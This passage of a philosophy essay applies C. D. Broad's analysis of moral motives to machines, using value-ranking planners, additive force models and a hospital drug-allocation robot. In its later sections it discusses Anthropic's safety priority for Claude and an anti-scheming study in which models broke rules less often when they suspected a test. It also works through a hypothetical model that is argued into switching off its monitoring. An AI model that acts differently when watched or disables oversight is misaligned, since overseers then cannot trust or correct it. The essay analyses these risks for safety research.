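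This condition may be too strict. In a study Vigani cites, adults with exceptional moral commitment said they felt they simply had to act as they did, and few people would admire them less for that. Podschwadek can answer that they could still have questioned their rules, even if they never did. But Huckleberry Finn is a problem for him, because Huck thinks protecting Jim is wrong, which is the opposite of belief B, and on Arpaly's view he deserves praise anyway. Podschwadek's condition, like Kant's, therefore belongs to one side of the dispute over moral worth, and someone who agrees with Arpaly will not accept that every praiseworthy machine must meet it.

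### Functional motives

Podschwadek leaves open whether MU14 is conscious. He counts any complex information structure as a belief if it plays the same role in a machine as beliefs play in people. One can similarly define a *functional motive* as a state of a machine that represents some fact about an act and, because of what it represents, makes the machine more or less likely to do the act.

The station robot has a functional motive if it represents the owner as needing the wallet and this makes it more likely to take the wallet to the office. If it then learned that the owner had thrown the wallet away, it would be less likely to take it there. The cash machine has no such motive for being honest. It represents the customer's balance and the amount requested, but nothing about cheating anyone.

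Güver defines desires by the behaviour they dispose an agent to, so on his account a functional motive might simply be a motive. Anyone who thinks that being attracted to an act must feel like something will disagree. The disagreement matters a great deal for judging whether the robot deserves credit, but less for predicting what it will do next. Broad's tests work equally well for functional motives. In the rest of this section, a machine's "motives" are functional ones, and its "moral judgments" are states that represent acts as required, permitted or wrong.

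The kind of motive affects what engineers have to build. Groff and Symons (2023) point out that different moral theories require moral agents to have different capacities, which require different technology. A machine with Ada's motive has to represent acts as right or wrong and favour the right ones, while a machine with Ben's has to recognise distress and favour relieving it, but needs no idea of rightness.

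### Ranking values above desires

*Logic-Based Ethical Planning* (Grandi, Lorini and colleagues, 2022) presents a method for a robot to choose between plans when it has both values and desires. The robot's ordinary goals count as desires. A designer writes each value or desire as a condition that a plan either meets or fails, such as "never do anything dangerous", and then sorts the values into levels from 1 (most important) to *m*.

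The desires all go into level μ, where μ is the robot's "degree of morality", a whole number from 1 to *m* + 1. Values above that level stay where they are, and the rest each move down one level. The desires come before every value at μ = 1 and after every value at μ = *m* + 1.

The robot compares two plans level by level, starting at level 1 and going down, using one of two rules. The *inclusion* rule looks at the first level where the plans satisfy different conditions. A plan wins if it satisfies every condition the other does and at least one more. If each plan satisfies a condition the other does not, neither wins. Under the *counting* rule, the winner is the plan that satisfies more conditions at the first level where the numbers differ.

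Grandi and colleagues give the example of a robot that delivers blood in a hospital. Its most important value is never to do anything dangerous, and its second is never to annoy anyone. It has two desires, to reach its destination and to reach it without delay. When someone is standing in its way, it can ask the person to move, which takes time, or sound an air horn, which is quick but annoying, and is dangerous near the operating theatre.

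With two levels of values, μ can be 1, 2 or 3:

| | μ = 1 | μ = 2 | μ = 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Ordinary corridor** | Horn | Horn | Ask |
| **Near the operating theatre** | Horn | Ask | Ask |

At μ = 3 in an ordinary corridor, neither plan is dangerous, so the robot moves on to its second value, which favours asking. At μ = 2, the robot's desires come before its wish not to annoy anyone, and only sounding the horn satisfies both desires. At μ = 1, the robot sounds the horn even beside the operating theatre. Grandi and colleagues therefore recommend restricting this robot to μ values of 2 and 3.

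The degree of morality closely resembles Simmons's reading of Kant, in which a person makes either duty or self-love a condition of the other. At μ = 3 the robot pursues its goals only as far as its values permit, while at μ = 1 it follows its values only when its goals leave the choice open.

The name is misleading, though. Grandi and colleagues suggest lowering μ from 3 to 2 when surgeons urgently need the blood. The robot then counts as less moral for annoying a visitor to save a patient, which most people would call the morally better choice. The designer has listed the patient's need, a moral consideration, as a desire. The value of μ alone therefore doesn't show whether the robot's desires are selfish, neutral or good.

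#### Two motives that are only enough together

Broad's classes include people like the conscript Jack, who needed both of his motives to enlist. Suppose a robot on a routine delivery passes a visitor who has dropped a bag of oranges. Stopping would satisfy two values, helping people and keeping the corridor clear, while driving on would satisfy only punctuality.

If punctuality is on a higher level than the other two values, the robot drives on, however many lower values favour stopping. If helping is on a higher level than punctuality, the robot stops, and would stop even if it did not care about the corridor. If all three are on the same level, the inclusion rule gives no answer, because each plan satisfies a value that the other does not. Whenever the rule selects a plan, any one of the values that favour it at the deciding level would have been enough. The robot can therefore be like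 George or Ivor, but not like Jack.

The counting rule does allow for a case like Jack's. With all three values on the same level, stopping wins by two to one. If the designer deletes either value that favours stopping, the result is a tie, which a lower value such as saving the battery can settle in favour of driving on. In that case, the robot needs both motives to stop.

But the counting rule counts every condition on a level equally, so it cannot directly represent a duty motive of strength 5 alongside two other motives of strength 2. A designer could get around this by listing an important aim in several forms. The blood robot's two desires already work this way, because a punctual delivery satisfies both and a late one satisfies only one.

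The inclusion rule can also represent the version of Jack who would face the danger only if he could both do right and keep his friends' respect. A designer could write "do right and keep their respect" as a single condition and rank it above safety. But that would be one motive with a complicated object rather than two motives that each contributed something.

Ranking has a large practical advantage because, as Grandi and colleagues point out, a single value or set of values always decides between two plans, so the robot can explain its choice by naming it. Anyone who doubts the explanation can delete that value and compare the plans again, which no one could do with Xavier's fear. Ranking works less well for values that a plan can satisfy to different degrees, such as kindness.

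### Adding up forces

Another approach is to add the motives together, as Broad's talk of "resultants" suggests. In one informal model of how a machine might become a moral agent, each reflex, habit or emotion is a force that pushes the machine towards some actions more than others. The machine's sense of what is most worth doing is also a force, and its reasoning affects this sense. The machine adds up the forces for each action and takes the action with the highest total. At first it is like Frankfurt's wanton, because it does not care which force prevails.

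Suppose a chatbot can give a user an honest opinion of his novel, flatter him, or decline to judge it. Only two forces affect its choice:

| | Honest opinion | Flattery | Decline |
|---|---|---|---|
| **Reasoning about what is worth doing** | 4 | 0 | 5 |
| **Wish to please** | 3 | 5 | 0 |
| **Total** | 7 | 5 | 5 |

The chatbot gives its honest opinion. It would have flattered him if not for the reasoning, and it would have declined to judge if not for the wish to please.

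In the model, reasoning is the "main cause" of an action if removing it would have changed what the machine did, and removing any other single force would not. In Broad's terms, reasoning would then be the only necessary motive. Here both reasoning and the wish to please are necessary, so neither is the main cause. Broad's earlier method of comparing one pair of alternatives at a time is more informative. The chatbot preferred honesty to flattery because of its reasoning, since the wish to please favoured flattery, but it preferred honesty to declining because of the wish to please.

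A motive can also be the only necessary one without being sufficient. Suppose that a machine has a duty motive of 5 and two other motives of 2 each in favour of an act, with 6 against it. The total in favour is 9, so the machine acts. Without duty the total would be 4, and the machine would not act. Without one of the other two motives it would be 7, and the machine would still act. Duty is therefore the main cause by the model's definition, but duty alone, at 5, would not have outweighed the 6 against. Broad would call the action semi-conscientious, with duty indispensable but inadequate.

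The definition therefore puts this machine in the same class as the conscript Harold, whose duty motive of 8 was both necessary and sufficient. If a software update removed this machine's two minor motives, it would stop doing its duty, while Harold would carry on. The definition also fails to count Ivor's duty motive, because he would have enlisted without it. Someone who wants to rely on a machine's reasoning should ask whether that reasoning is sufficient as well as necessary.

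Subtracting a force's numbers is also not enough to delete it, because deleting one force can change the others. In this model, a machine that loses its reasoning still has some sense of what is worth doing, but a different one. A chatbot that cannot reason about honesty might become more eager to please, which would change the numbers for its other motives. The same difficulty applies to Broad's tests on people, as when Ivor's resentment of his friends weakened his sense of duty.

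### A priority on safety

A language model's motives result from training, not from a written ranking or table of forces, and engineers can only partly inspect them. Cosmos Institute's *Are Frontier Models Good at Ethics?*, by a moral and political philosopher, argues that these models are remarkably capable at some kinds of reasoning about norms, although many recent papers focus on their limitations. Skill in moral reasoning is evidence of good judgment but only weak evidence of good motives, since Rufus could also explain as well as anyone why he ought to return the wallet.

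In January 2026, the AI company Anthropic published a constitution describing the values and character it hopes its language model, Claude, will have. Anthropic considered training a model only to conform to outside instructions. Such a model would refuse to help build a biological weapon because its makers forbid it, not because it cares about the people the weapon would kill. Anthropic worried that if the model ever stopped caring about conformity, it would have no other reason to behave well. The company also rejected the opposite option of letting a model act purely on its own judgment, because imperfect training could give a model bad values without its knowing.

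Anthropic therefore wants Claude to have good values and to give very high priority to what it calls broad safety, which mainly means not undermining people's ability to oversee and correct AI systems. It wants this priority not to depend on Claude's other values, and describes each as insurance in case training fails to instil the other.

In Broad's terms, this is deliberate overdetermination. Ivor's second motive made it hard to say whether he acted conscientiously, but an engineer welcomes a second motive because the machine can still act on it if the first one fails.

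The two motives must also be able to fail separately. If training fails to instil each motive in one model in 100, and the failures are independent, one model in 10,000 will lack both. But the same training process produces both motives, so whatever damages one may damage the other. If half of the models that lack the first motive also lack the second, one in 200 of all models will lack both.

A more serious difficulty arises when the motives conflict. Suppose a model has Ivor's numbers, with a safety priority of 8, a concern for people of 7, and an opposing motive of 6 to switch off its monitoring because this would help it finish a task. Either of the first two motives would be enough to stop it. Then someone convinces the model that switching off the monitoring would save lives. Its concern for people now adds to the opposing motive, which brings the total against safety to 13, so the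 safety priority of 8 is no longer enough to stop it.

This is Herman's objection to Henson's fitness report, applied to a machine. Requiring the duty motive to overcome an opposed motive seemed too strict as a test of whether Harold deserved credit. An engineer can reasonably require the same of a model's safety priority, because that priority exists for cases in which the model's moral judgment has gone wrong.

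Anthropic asks Claude to weigh its priorities as a whole, with safety generally prevailing, rather than follow a strict ranking in which safety always comes first. Anthropic accepts that this priority on safety would stop Claude from resisting oversight even if resisting were right. Nobody can yet reliably tell a model with good judgment from one with bad judgment, so the priority restrains both to protect people from the second.

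### When a model thinks it is being tested

In September 2025, Apollo Research, which tests AI models for deception, and OpenAI published *Stress Testing Deliberative Alignment for Anti-Scheming Training*. They trained models to reason, before acting, about a set of principles against "covert actions", such as secretly breaking a rule or deliberately doing badly on a test. They then tried the models on 26 evaluations, with more than 180 environments, that were unlike the training. In OpenAI's o3 model, the rate of covert actions fell from 13% to 0.4%.

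This is a large improvement in behaviour, but the researchers could not rule out that it came partly from the models suspecting a test. The models' written reasoning often showed this suspicion, and the researchers found causal evidence that it made covert actions less common.

A model that follows a rule during a test may therefore be like Kant's shopkeeper in a busy market, who may be honest only to keep her customers. Simmons tests whether she is honest on principle by imagining that she has a monopoly. The equivalent test for a model is a situation that it takes to be real.

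Suppose a model breaks a rule in 1 of 100 runs when it thinks it is being tested, and in 6 of 100 when it does not. If suspecting a test never makes it break the rule, then it would have broken the rule without that suspicion in 5 of the 99 runs where it suspected a test and obeyed. In the other 94 it would have obeyed anyway, but the comparison does not show why. It may have acted on the principle, followed a habit from training, or had no reason to break the rule.

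The researchers also cannot simply trust a model's written reasoning. It is useful evidence, as Xavier's testimony was, but it may leave out something that affected the decision. Engineers have a better chance of checking than a tribunal does, because they can run the same model thousands of times, changing one feature of its situation each time. That advantage shrinks if the model becomes good at recognising artificial situations, because each attempt to remove one motive then introduces another.

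### Which motives a designer should want

Groff and Symons suggest that a machine with what Aristotle called full moral virtue would solve the alignment problem, the problem of getting AI systems to act well. Such a machine would judge correctly and want to do what it judged right. A designer who cannot be sure that a machine will judge well has to ask how each motive would lead it to act if its judgment were wrong.

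If a machine that distributes a scarce drug in a hospital has Ada's motive, it wants to do whatever is right. It therefore responds to moral arguments, so it can learn that it has been treating some group of patients unfairly and correct itself. Campolo, an independent AI researcher, asks how someone in the year 1500 could have built a machine able to explain why witch hunts are a terrible idea, when many people around its designer thought the opposite. A machine that simply obeyed its designer's moral rules might have helped with the hunts, while one that wanted to do right and could reason about what that was might have refused.

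But the same motive can make a bad argument dangerous. If a clever user convinces the machine that patients over 80 have no claim to the drug, it will withhold the drug from them, and a stronger duty motive will make matters worse. The machine will then resemble Ada after the lecture that persuaded her to keep wallets, or Broad's conscientious Thug.

A machine with Ben's motive cares directly about the patients and wants to relieve their suffering. It would probably go on treating the 85-year-olds whatever it came to believe about its duty, just as Huck protected Jim. This is a good reason to want direct concern in a machine whose moral beliefs may be false. However, the machine might give the whole supply to the patient who is suffering most visibly, because it does not care whether the distribution is fair. Explaining the mistake would give it no reason to change unless the explanation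 also drew its attention to the suffering of others. It resembles the sympathetic man who helped Herman's art thief. Training may also have taught it to care about patients' reports of pain instead of the pain itself.

A machine that both cares about the patients and wants to do right has some protection if either motive goes wrong. If its moral theory is mistaken, its concern for the patients may still keep it from acting on the mistake. If its concern is too narrow, its wish to do right may lead it to consider others. Isserow doubted that having both motives makes a person's act any better. Even if she is right, an engineer has reason to want both, because the engineer's goal is to prevent harm, not to earn the machine more credit.

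If a machine acts from both duty and concern for patients, one motive can hide the failure of the other. If its concern for patients disappeared during an update, it might go on distributing the drug correctly from duty alone, and nobody would notice until its moral judgment also failed. Hospitals check for a similar hidden failure in their backup generators by switching off the mains supply from time to time. Engineers would likewise have to test each motive without the other, for example by giving the machine a false moral argument in a simulation and seeing whether its concern for patients holds.

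The best choice therefore seems to be Ivor's class, in which the wish to do right and direct concern for people are each sufficient for ordinary good conduct. Broad called such actions only semi-conscientious, but their superfluous motive makes them attractive here. The machine should also have a separate motive for letting people check and correct it, strong enough to outweigh the other two together. The pharmacists can then override the machine when its moral judgment is wrong, but they will sometimes override it when it is right, and some patients will go without a drug they should have had.
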